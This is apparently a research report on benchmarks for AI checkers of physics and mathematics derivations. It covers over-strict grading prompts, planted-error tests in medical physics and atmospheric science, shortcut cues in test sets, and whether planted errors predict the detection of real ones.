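Kong and colleagues examined the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The model had rejected these proofs for leaving out steps that mathematicians conventionally omit, for stating something in an equivalent way, or for harmless notation. In one case, it rejected a stability argument for using a standard linearization without repeating the routine derivation.

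Linearization is also one of the most common moves in physics. To test whether an equilibrium at x = 0 is stable, one keeps only the terms proportional to x in the equation of motion and drops the higher powers. Take dx/dt = −kx + x³. For k = 1, the linear equation correctly predicts that small disturbances die away. For k = 0, the linear equation is dx/dt = 0, which predicts that a small disturbance stays small forever, but under the full equation a disturbance of 0.1 grows without limit by t = 50. The sentence "we drop the cubic term, since x is small" would look the same in both derivations, so a checker has to look at k to judge it.

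The prompt may have contributed to GPT-5.5's objection. Kong and colleagues told the models to treat a claim as correct only if the proof justified it adequately, and to judge plausible but under-justified steps conservatively. The experts evidently considered the omission in the stability argument too routine to count even as a recoverable error.

Stronger models may be more prone to rejecting valid proofs. For 31 of the problems, Kong and colleagues compared how well the models wrote proofs with how well they checked them. Models that wrote better proofs rejected more of the flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more of the valid ones (a correlation of −0.49 between writing quality and the share of valid proofs accepted). With only 11 model settings, the second correlation could be due to chance. If it is real, better models won't necessarily raise fewer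 false alarms on physics derivations.

In the steering experiment introduced in the first section, Zhou and colleagues changed how strict Qwen3-8B was without retraining it. On ProcessBench problems from the MATH collection, steering the model towards strictness reduced its under-critical mistakes by up to 33.3%, and steering it towards leniency reduced its over-critical mistakes by up to 56.5%.

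To avoid this trade-off, they then chose the direction of the push separately for each solution. A small classifier estimates from the model's internal state whether the solution is correct, and the method steers towards leniency if it probably is and towards strictness if it probably isn't. With Qwen3-8B on all of ProcessBench, this raised the harmonic mean from 69.9 to 72.3. On Hard2Verify, it raised the score of FARE-20B, a model trained for evaluation, from 41.5 to 51.1. The rates behind the Hard2Verify scores correspond to finding the first error in 59 flawed solutions instead of 45, and accepting 34 of the 42 correct ones instead of 32. Both rates improved, so the gain doesn't come only from a change of threshold. The model's internal state seems to have contained some information about whether a solution was right that its verdict didn't fully reflect.

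Model size matters less for judging proofs than one might expect. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had two leading models and four smaller open ones judge olympiad proofs that people had graded. The average of each model's accuracy on valid proofs and on flawed proofs ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models more often gave different verdicts on the same proof in repeated runs. They also accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but the rate at which they rejected valid proofs was only 1.1 points higher.

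Naik and colleagues noticed that the smaller models let errors through in two ways. Some repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Others silently invented the missing part of an argument and then judged the proof as if it had been there. This is a mistake in grading an olympiad, because the student has to supply the argument. A good reader of a physics derivation also fills in the reason for an unexplained standard move, but then checks that the reason is true in the case at hand.

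Better prompts improved the small models. Naik and colleagues used a coding agent to search for sets of prompts that each check for a different problem, such as false lemmas or conclusions that don't follow. With one set, gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of 140 known errors, but the individual prompts raised false alarms on up to 37% of valid proofs. They therefore checked each proof with 12 calls, using eight different prompts, and accepted it if at least 8 calls did. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the two leading models.

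### A grading prompt that objects to swapped limits

The most harmful prompt in Naik and colleagues' comparison is unusually relevant to physics. It comes from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, July 2025), which describes a system that solved five of that year's six IMO problems. In this system, a model writes a solution, checks it with the prompt, revises it and checks again.

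Huang and Yang tell the checker to accept a solution "only if every step is rigorously justified". It must sort the flaws it finds into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. For a gap, it should explain what is missing, assume that the conclusion is true and continue checking. They illustrate the format with two invented findings, a critical error in which a solution uses a false rule for subtracting inequalities and a justification gap in which a solution swaps a limit and an integral without proving, for example, uniform convergence.

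Other researchers have reused the prompt widely, often with this example intact. It appears in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a platform for testing models on mathematics, and in *Discover and Prove* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems in Lean. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, reprinted it and measured its effect by comparing it with a milder prompt that allows small slips and skipped steps that need little work.

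| gpt-oss-120b, majority of five verdicts | Huang and Yang's prompt | Milder prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted, first set | 45% | 99% |
| Accepted proofs that are correct, first set | 94% | 46% |
| Correct proofs accepted, second set | 26% | 79% |
| Accepted proofs that are correct, second set | 95% | 74% |

With the strict prompt, a proof that the model accepts is far more likely to be correct, but the model also rejects most correct proofs. Naik and colleagues saw the same tendency in newer models, and their version of the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's average accuracy by 27.3%. They suspect that checking one step at a time makes the model miss parts of the proof that would have resolved its objection.

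Huang and Yang acknowledge that some of the gaps their system reports "are not really gaps for mathematicians". These reports do little harm within the system, because it can review them and the author model can add a sentence of explanation, but nobody will add such a sentence to a published physics paper in response to a checker's objection.

The prompt would not work for the first matched pair in the section on swapping limits, where setting ε to zero inside the integral is right for exp(−εx²)/(1 + x²) and wrong for ε/(x² + ε²). Neither derivation proves that the swap is allowed, so a checker that follows the example will call both steps justification gaps and assume that both results are true. It then fails the pair, because it has rejected the valid twin if a gap counts as a rejection and accepted the flawed one if it doesn't.

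A checker could avoid this by working out the second integral and reporting a critical error, which the prompt allows. But Huang and Yang also tell it to act as a verifier, not a solver, and not to fill gaps, which discourages the calculation that would distinguish the two cases. For physics, it would make more sense to ask the checker to state the condition under which each standard move is valid, check whether that condition holds in the case at hand, and call the step false only if the condition fails and the result changes. I know of no test of such a prompt.

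Textbook mathematics would suffer too. *Formalizing the Classical Isoperimetric Inequality in the Two-Dimensional Case* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the result about circles mentioned above. Textbooks usually swap the infinite sum and the integral in this proof with a brief remark. Lean requires a theorem that permits the swap, and using that theorem requires showing that the integrals of the terms' absolute values have a finite sum. The textbooks' swap is valid because each term's absolute value is at most the sum of the absolute values of its two coefficients, and these sums have a finite total.

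### What these sets leave out

Some natural errors in these benchmarks resemble disguised errors. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then treated it as general. The annotators objected that two polynomials that agree at one point need not have the same coefficients. Comparing coefficients is a standard move, but it is valid only if the polynomials agree everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, accepted the step without comment.

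We can't tell how often checkers miss errors of this kind, because the benchmarks don't isolate them. The closest category in AdvancedMathBench, misapplied theorems, accounts for only 1 of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. The model may be good at catching such errors, or the set may contain very few of them. The category also combines theorems whose conditions fail with theorems whose conditions the proof didn't check, so even a larger sample wouldn't separate false steps from justification gaps.

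The sets also contain no moves that are valid because of the physical situation. A mathematics problem normally states everything the solver may assume. In a physics derivation, the validity of replacing an electron gas's response with its static value depends on whether the charge being screened is at rest, which the author may have mentioned two pages earlier or not at all. A checker's false-alarm rate on olympiad proofs, where graders expect a reason for each step, is therefore weak evidence about its false-alarm rate on physics.

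These sets also lack sound twins, so their valid and flawed solutions differ in problems, authors and style, and a checker can exploit those differences. Mahdavi and colleagues demonstrated this on a different collection of model-written proofs graded by humans. They wrote a rule that labels a proof incorrect if its problem contains the word "triangle", correct if the proof contains a row of three dashes, and incorrect otherwise. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry and the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separate sections with dashes.

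Training on such data can have a similar effect. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the collection's grades, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on a separate set. But on problems with known final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer barely changed, from 60% to 63%. They suspect that the model mostly learned to notice missing justifications and other faults of style. A checker that did this in a physics derivation would object to sound steps as well as flawed ones.

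## Physics tests with planted errors and changed regimes

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public set of disguised errors in theoretical physics. A few projects each come close in one respect. Abram's proposal to plant such errors in papers is only a design. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in physics, has a grading category for unjustified assumptions, but it applies to mistakes in models' own answers, and models don't have to check anything. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes one solution that misstates a rule but uses the numbers that the correct rule would give. The solution passes every automatic check, and only some of the judges notice the error.

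The most useful measurements come from two neighbouring fields. Medical physics now has a test that uses planted errors to evaluate checkers. Atmospheric science has a test of whether models detect that a familiar formula no longer applies, though it has them solve problems rather than check solutions.

### Checking a colleague's worksheet

Medical physicists turn a doctor's prescription into settings for a radiation machine, and a second person checks the calculation because a mistake can harm patients. For *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) wrote ten programs that generate such calculations, and five of the programs also generate checking tasks. For a checking task, the program draws realistic inputs, such as a beam energy and a field size, and writes a worksheet that is presented as a colleague's work. Each numbered step shows a formula, the numbers put into it and the result. Half of the worksheets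 are correct, and the others each contain one planted error that is carried through every later step. The model has to say whether the worksheet is correct and, if it isn't, name the first wrong step and give the corrected result. In a second format, the model gets the same inputs but sees only the colleague's final number.

Of the 150 errors in the test, 44 leave out a factor, 58 use a wrong formula or quantity, 14 confuse units and 34 are arithmetic slips. A checker that only redid the arithmetic would catch 23% of the errors.

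Nusrat tested 12 models in October 2026, two of them on half of the items.

| Model | Errors caught, worksheet | False alarms, worksheet | Errors caught, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 1% |
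| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% |

The top five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both formats and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. These figures slightly understate the models' accuracy because seven of the planted errors reported a correct value of a different quantity, such as the machine setting for a whole course of treatment instead of one session, and the result-only prompt didn't specify the intended quantity. Without those items, the five models caught at least 99.3% of the errors in bare results.

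But most of the errors were large. In 85% of cases the error changed the final result by 5% or more, and in 55% by more than 20%. A rule that flags any result outside the usual range for that type of problem, without doing any calculation, caught 37% of the errors with 5% false alarms. GPT-6 Luna caught 93% of the worksheet errors that changed the result by more than 20%, but only 64% of those that changed it by less than 5%.

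GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the same two worksheet errors. Both worksheets corrected an instrument reading for air density using a reference temperature of 20 °C. The International Atomic Energy Agency's code of practice uses that temperature, but the problems required an American protocol whose reference is 22 °C, so the dose was wrong by 0.68%. Like the factorization formula in Schwartz's calculation, the step was correct in a similar setting. Both models rejected both calculations when shown only the results.

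### Reading the steps or redoing the sum

Hiding the working mainly changed how strict most of the weaker models were. gpt-oss-120b caught 83% of the errors with 5% false alarms when it saw the worksheet, and 97% with 25% false alarms when it saw only the result. Its sensitivity d′ hardly differed, at 2.6 with the worksheet and 2.5 without, but its bias c moved from +0.36 (lenient) to −0.57 (strict). For gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Large 3, hiding the working also made the verdicts clearly less accurate overall.

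A model that checks a bare result, without the derivation, probably raises false alarms because it has to redo the calculation and makes mistakes of its own. Nusrat simulated a checker that flags any result that differs from the model's own answer to the same problem. For five of the seven weaker models, the simulated false-alarm rate was within 2.7 percentage points of the actual rate. All 37 of gpt-oss-120b's false alarms on bare results came with a wrong "corrected" value, so a physicist who trusted them would have replaced a right number with a wrong one. If only 1% of calculations contained errors, at most 9% of any weaker model's alarms on bare results would be real.

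In research-level physics, an independent calculation can be as hard as the original, so the ability to judge the written steps matters more. Worksheet scores are the better guide to that ability, although a model could recalculate the answer there too.

### The missing inverse-square correction

One worksheet error in the main test led Nusrat to run a separate experiment, and its results look very different from the table above.

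A radiation machine delivers its dose in monitor units, and a calibration fixes how much dose one unit gives at a reference point. In these problems, the reference point is at the depth of maximum dose, d_max, below a water surface 100 cm from the source, so it is 100 + d_max centimetres from the source. The tumour is only 100 cm from the source, at the point the machine rotates around. Since radiation weakens with the square of the distance, the tumour gets more dose per unit than the reference point, by the factor ((100 + d_max)/100)². This factor is 1.030 when d_max = 1.5 cm. In one example, the right setting is 307.7 units, and a worksheet without the correction gives 317. Across the set, omitting the correction would give patients 3.0 to 6.5% too much radiation.

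Nusrat presented each of 20 sets of inputs in five ways: as a problem to solve, as a worksheet with and without the correction, and as a bare result with and without the correction. The experiment is exploratory because he chose this error after seeing models miss it.

| Out of 20 | Own calculation right | Flawed worksheets rejected | Sound worksheets rejected | Flawed results rejected | Sound results rejected |
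|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

The three weaker models accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 flawed worksheets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had caught 99% of the worksheet errors in the main test, including all 44 omitted factors, so its overall score did not reveal this weakness. It never applied the correction in its own calculations, and in five of its acceptances it stated that this kind of treatment setup doesn't need one. On bare results, it accepted all 20 wrong numbers and rejected 19 of the 20 right ones, a net score H − F of −95%, which is worse than guessing would plausibly produce. A strongly negative net score on one type of move is a sign that the checker is consistently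 applying the wrong physics.

GPT-6 Luna's failure is more worrying for anyone designing a checker. It applied the correction in 17 of 20 of its own calculations, yet accepted 16 worksheets that left it out. It evidently knew the correction but didn't use it when reading someone else's steps. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, caught every flawed worksheet but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong bare results, even though it got all 20 of its own calculations right.

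The omission is close to a disguised error, because Sonnet's claim is sometimes true. If the calibration specifies the dose at the rotation point itself, no correction is needed. But Nusrat's sound worksheets all include the correction, so a checker could get every pair right by always demanding it. A stricter matched pair would use the ten-step worksheet without the correction in both cases and change only the input sentence that says where the calibration point is. The result of 317 units would then be right in only one case, and a checker that always demanded the correction would raise a false alarm there.

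### Length cues and a misread rule

Using the same worksheet twice would also remove length as a cue. When an error leaves out a factor, the text about that factor disappears, so flawed worksheets tend to be shorter. Nusrat found that a rule flagging any worksheet shorter than 99% of the correct ones of its type would catch 38% of the planted errors, with at most 2% false alarms for any type. For one type of shielding problem, it would catch 79%. In the inverse-square experiment, every correct worksheet had 11 steps and every flawed one had 10.

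This probably didn't help the models much, because each saw one worksheet at a time and would have needed to know how long a correct one usually is. The weaker models accepted the short worksheets anyway. But a model trained on the public generators could learn the rule. The word "pitch" would also give the error away, because in the worksheets for CT scan doses it appears only when the colleague has wrongly divided by pitch.

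Nusrat checked the reference answers with a second program written from the same specification as the first, and the two agreed on 60,000 items to within about one part in 10¹⁵. But the specification misstated a rule from a national report on radiation shielding, so both programs were wrong in the same way. He noticed only when he read the report itself, after the tests. The four best models gave nine calculation answers that didn't match the reference, and four of those followed the report where the problem misstated it or left a factor open. A second program written from the same formula is therefore a weak certificate. Certificates for a physics set need a different method, such as the sum over energy levels that confirmed the box example. Medical physicists have not yet reviewed the items.

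### When a familiar formula stops applying

A test can break a validity condition by leaving a correction out of a worksheet, or by keeping the formula and changing the situation. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with 72 formulas from atmospheric and environmental science in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*.

For each formula, Ran and colleagues wrote four nearly identical problems that differ in one sentence or one quantity. The standard formula holds in the "inside" version and fails in the "outside" version. The other two repeat the outside version, one adding the correct formula and the other a warning that the standard one does not apply. The researchers kept a formula only if it was within 2% of the correct answer in the inside version and off by at least 15% in the outside version.

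| Standard formula | Fails when | Standard answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming effect of CO₂ grows in proportion to the added concentration | The increase is large | 6.72 W/m² | 4.35 W/m² |
| Stokes's law for the speed of a falling particle | The particle is about as small as the distance air molecules travel between collisions | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| Saturation vapour pressure grows linearly with temperature | The temperature change is large | 33.5 hPa | 42.5 hPa |
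| Width of a spectral line is proportional to pressure | The pressure is so low that thermal motion sets the width | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |

The tests covered nine open models with up to 31 billion parameters, most of them both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). All 16 configurations were less accurate outside the regime where the standard formula holds, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of what the standard formula gives, so the models often made the mistake that a disguised error imitates. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost 12 to 32 points with thinking off.

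Stating the correct formula closed most of the gap, but warning that the standard formula fails recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points. This suggests that for many of these problems, the difficulty is finding the replacement formula. On 17 of the formulas, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 23% of the outside problems right unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula.

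Thinking greatly improved the scores of the two stronger models for which Ran and colleagues report it. On 46 textbook problems altered so that the usual method fails, GPT-5.5 rose from 78.3% to 98.6% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 56.5% to 97.1%. Neither model had thinking turned on for the separate set of 72 formulas. Smaller models didn't benefit reliably, and for some of them the gap between inside and outside problems grew. More reasoning also helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 only a little with the inverse-square correction. At high effort it solved 6 of the 20 problems in the main test instead of 1, and it left out the correction in the other 14.

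### From solving to checking

A derivation checker has an easier task than these solvers in one respect, because it only needs to know that the standard formula fails, not what replaces it. But the checker reads a confidently worded line that already uses the formula, whereas a solver starts from scratch. GPT-6 Luna's results suggest that this difference can matter a great deal.

Ran and colleagues came closest to testing a checker when they asked models to report, along with each solution, whether the standard formula was valid. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking off, called it invalid on 32% of problems outside the formula's valid regime and 6% of those inside it. The model could therefore partly tell the two cases apart (d′ of about 1.1), but it was strongly biased toward calling the formula valid. It also did not act on its verdicts. Among its wrong answers to outside problems, about half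 matched the standard formula, whether it had just called that formula valid or invalid.

After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, two small Qwen models solved many more outside problems, but their net scores for judging validity fell by 9.5 and 15.2 points on the formulas they had learned. Adding a reward for correct validity judgments raised the net scores on formulas outside the training set by 25 and 55 points, compared with rewarding answers alone. Developers who want good checkers may therefore have to train models specifically to check, and problem-solving scores could mislead them about how well a model checks.

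The problems carry over well because each formula comes with a validity condition and certified answers on both sides of it. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide at a concentration of C parts per million, relative to 280, is 5.35 ln(C/280) watts per square metre. Suppose a derivation contains the sentence, "The effect is proportional to the added concentration, so it equals 5.35 (C − 280)/280." At C = 290 this gives 0.191 instead of 0.188, an error of 1.8%. At C = 560 it gives 5.35 instead of 3.71, an error of 44%. The same sentence can therefore be an acceptable approximation in one derivation and an error in the other, provided that the problem states how accurate the answer must be.

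This pair requires a checker to identify which regime applies, which the original problems don't require of a solver. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a solver can get both answers right by using the logarithm every time. However, a checker that insists on the logarithm will reject the sound derivation at C = 290.

### Irrelevant details and missing premises

A checker should change its verdict when the validity condition fails and keep it when nothing relevant has changed. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, provide a way to test the second requirement. They wrote 155 families of four physics problems. Within each family, the problems differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A computer algebra system certified that the answer stays the same.

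They then measured how much probability a model assigned to the correct answer in each version. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, that probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65 in half of the 140 families they scored. Llama-3.1-8B showed such a drop in 23%. Some of the largest drops came from a distracting number close to the right answer, such as a torque of 6.9 N·m on an unconnected device when the answer was 6.928 N·m. The model's answer often stayed the same despite the drop in confidence, and current large models may not show such drops. But the method is easy to copy. A few items in a physics set could have a third version that changes only an irrelevant number. If a checker's verdict changes with that number, the checker is reacting to something other than the physics.

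Models also seem to be poor at reviewing their own work in unfamiliar physics. In a June 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned about three worlds with altered physical laws, including one where force equals mass times velocity. They then reviewed their answers in a fresh session. They reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. In the most complex world, the models nearly always got the direction of a change right but often calculated its size with the ordinary laws.

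Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) found this problem earlier, in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*. They asked GPT-4 to derive physics results from given starting equations, then withheld some of those equations. Its accuracy fell from 83% with all the equations to 73% with one missing and 57% with two missing, though the graders were lenient about the physics. Some derivations used algebra that is valid for other quantities but not for the ones involved. One obtained Gauss's law by cancelling integrals, which works only if the electric field and charge density are the same everywhere. Another treated position and momentum as if their order in a product didn't matter, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of quantum operators. Although GPT-4 is long out of date, both steps would still make good test items.

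### How hard a new set must be

A set of textbook calculations with large planted errors would probably be too easy for the best models when released. Most of their few apparent failures could then come from bad labels. Ansari and colleagues found many such faults in existing physics benchmarks, and they call for new, hard and properly verified tasks.

Making the errors smaller may not make the test hard enough, though it is the simplest way to add difficulty. The five strongest checkers in Nusrat's main test caught every worksheet error that changed the result by less than 5%, except for the two 20 °C errors that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed. In theoretical physics, very small errors can also lead to disputes about whether an approximation is good enough.

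It seems better to vary how much a checker has to work out to see that the condition fails. The black hole in anti-de Sitter space from the section on surface terms allows at least three levels of difficulty. In each, the derivation makes the same mistake of evaluating an integral at the black hole solution at a temperature of 0.30/ℓ, where hot empty space has the lower action. In an easy version, the problem gives both actions. In a harder one, it gives only the temperature above which the black hole dominates, 1/(πℓ). In the hardest, it gives neither the actions nor this temperature, so the checker has to find the competing solution and calculate its action.

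Item writers can also look for hard moves by first having models solve the underlying problems. Ran and colleagues found that some formulas are hard for almost every model. All the open models failed on seven of the 72, including the linear rule for vapour pressure, and difficulty did not detectably depend on the branch of atmospheric science. This should not be the only filter, though. For GPT-6 Luna, it would have excluded the inverse-square correction, because the model usually solved those problems, yet it still accepted the flawed worksheets.

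The sound derivations must also be hard to judge. Nusrat's correct worksheets show every formula and number, so a strict checker has little to object to, and the five best models rejected at most 2% of them. Checkers would probably reject far more sound physics derivations, which leave many steps unexplained. The sound derivations in the test should therefore include unexplained standard moves, some of them in unusual settings where the move is still valid.

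A pilot can show whether the difficulty is right before anyone pays for 200 pairs. The writers could finish 40 pairs across the difficulty levels and run them on two or three of the strongest available models with thinking on. If one of these models gets more than 36 right, most of the remaining pairs should be at the hardest level. Some easy pairs are worth keeping because many laboratories will use cheaper or open models, which still differed widely in Nusrat's test.

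## Whether planted errors predict the detection of real ones

A test set of planted errors is useful only if checkers that do well on it also catch real errors. Nobody seems to have tested this for physics derivations. Litvak leaves the question open for psychology papers too, since it is unknown how the 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. The evidence comes mostly from software, mathematics and very small models.

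### Why plant errors at all

The main advantage of planted errors is that the planter knows where they are. Naik and colleagues used graded proofs whose errors weren't marked. With a strict grading prompt, their models rejected almost every flawed proof, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had found the real errors or were rejecting nearly everything.

Planting also lets researchers control the type and number of errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted errors for this reason in a study of human readers, putting exactly one hand-checked error in each of 42 worked solutions.

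Natural errors can also be scarce. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested whether a model catches more errors when it reviews three of an agent's proposed steps at a time instead of one. Besides planted errors, it used all 31 suitable errors that the agent made by itself. On those, reviewing three steps at a time raised the detection rate by an estimated 9.7 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −3.2 to 25.8, so the effect could be zero.

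A collection of natural errors also goes out of date as models stop making the mistakes in it, and the mistakes that remain aren't necessarily easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models and found that larger and better-trained ones were more accurate, but that their explanations didn't help readers recognize wrong answers any more easily.

### Planted and real bugs in software

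Software engineers have studied this problem for much longer. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to working code, and the mutation score is the share of these planted bugs that a set of tests detects. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews early comparisons with real bugs. Carefully selected automatic changes predicted well how many real bugs the tests would catch, but bugs planted by hand could make the tests look worse than they were. So planted errors can be too hard to detect as well as too easy. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the standard automatic changes may contain too many simple arithmetic and logic slips, the equivalent of a flipped sign in physics, and too few flaws in the algorithm itself.

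The closest precedent for the study that physics needs is *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026). Language models in 13 settings wrote tests for the correct versions of 318 Java functions in which programmers had once found and fixed a real bug. Across the 13 settings, the average mutation score and the share of real bugs caught correlated at 0.86. With so few settings, the 95% interval is wide, about 0.59 to 0.96. An adjusted version of the mutation score correlated at only 0.49, which could be due to chance.

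Within any one model, the number of planted bugs its tests caught in a function correlated only weakly with whether they caught the real one. Planted bugs were therefore useful for choosing between models, but not for predicting whether a model would catch a given real bug.

This experiment differs from checking derivations because the models read the correct code and wrote tests to catch later mistakes, whereas a derivation checker reads the flawed version. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy code instead, the mutation score no longer applied, because it requires tests that the given code passes. Another common measure, the share of the code that the tests run, no longer predicted which bugs the tests would find. One buggy function treated two identical pieces of text as different because the program stored them in different formats. The model treated this as the intended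 behaviour and wrote a test that required it. A derivation checker makes much the same mistake when it accepts a disguised error.

### Planted errors and a model's own

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared planted and real errors directly in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions. In the second copy's training data, a fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

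They then gave the second copy solutions that stopped right after an error and counted how often it recognized the error. Some of the errors were planted, and the first copy had made the others.

| | Planted errors recognized | Model-made errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors were realistic, so a lack of realism does not explain the result. Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication errors from each model and, for each one, generated 10,000 planted errors at the same step. In at least 95% of cases, at least one planted error matched the model's error digit for digit.

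Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. A planted error can fall anywhere, but a model makes its own errors in places it finds difficult, and whatever caused such an error probably also makes it hard to recognize. If the same is true in physics, a broken validity condition will be easier to catch at a randomly chosen step than at a step where models make their own errors. This is another reason to have models solve the underlying problems first, as the previous section suggested.

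The experiment is limited evidence about derivation checkers. The models were tiny, and they had to interrupt a solution they were continuing rather than review a finished one. They had also trained on planted errors, so the result is more worrying for people who train checkers on such errors than for people who only use them for testing.

Scores can also depend on how the errors are planted. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had people write 48 flawed solutions to olympiad problems and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 48 more. They then asked other models to mark each solution from 0 to 7. The models' results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89, but their marks were less accurate on the human-written set, except for those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did much worse on the Claude-written set. Who plants the errors therefore affects the models'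 scores more than their ranking, though neither set contained natural errors.

Reviews of whole papers also provide some indirect evidence. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested seven reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The paper's own system, which logs claims to verify as it reads, mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. In some of the others, it had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. The next best system mentioned the error in 21% of its reviews, and the worst in 2%.

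Fang and colleagues also had language models rate the same systems' reviews of 1,000 unaltered conference papers. Systems that detected a larger share of the planted errors tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But a review can be specific and well argued without finding a real error, so this is weak evidence that detecting planted errors predicts detecting real ones.

### Disguised errors that nobody planted

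Models make disguised errors on their own. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own research. All eight proofs failed, and each depended on at least one important claim that the model hadn't justified.

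One question concerned a quantum field that interacts with itself in three dimensions. The model's answer relied on the claim that the field's probability distribution is equivalent to that of a field without interactions, meaning that the same events have zero probability under both. The answer described this as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and the rest followed correctly from it. This was in effect the flawed half of a matched pair, because the claim is true in two dimensions and a finite volume but false in three dimensions, which was the point of the question.

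In another attempt at the same question, the model expanded powers of a shifted field using ordinary algebra, although the expansion requires correction terms in three dimensions. In a number theory proof, it applied an existing theorem to an integral with an extra factor that the theorem doesn't cover.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a simple audit to find such claims. A program searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a small model then judges whether the sentence makes an important claim without support. The audit confirmed five sentences, all of them real problems (100% precision), but they came from only four of the eight proofs (50% recall). The other four contained no such phrase. They used a theorem or a manipulation where its conditions failed, as the planted errors in this report do. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee think that comparing each named theorem's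 conditions with the case at hand would have caught three of these four.

The sample is very small, and the 95% intervals are 57–100% for precision and 22–78% for recall. It included no sound proofs, so the audit's false-alarm rate on them is unknown. The program also picked out a sixth sentence, which called an elementary fact "well-known". This would have been the only test of a harmless phrase, but the judging software crashed on it. The audit would probably be less precise in physics, where such phrases are very common in sound papers.

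### How common disguised errors are in physics now

There would be little reason to test for disguised errors if strong models no longer made them. The best recent counts come from *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, at the level of a hard graduate course or early research. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem correctly.

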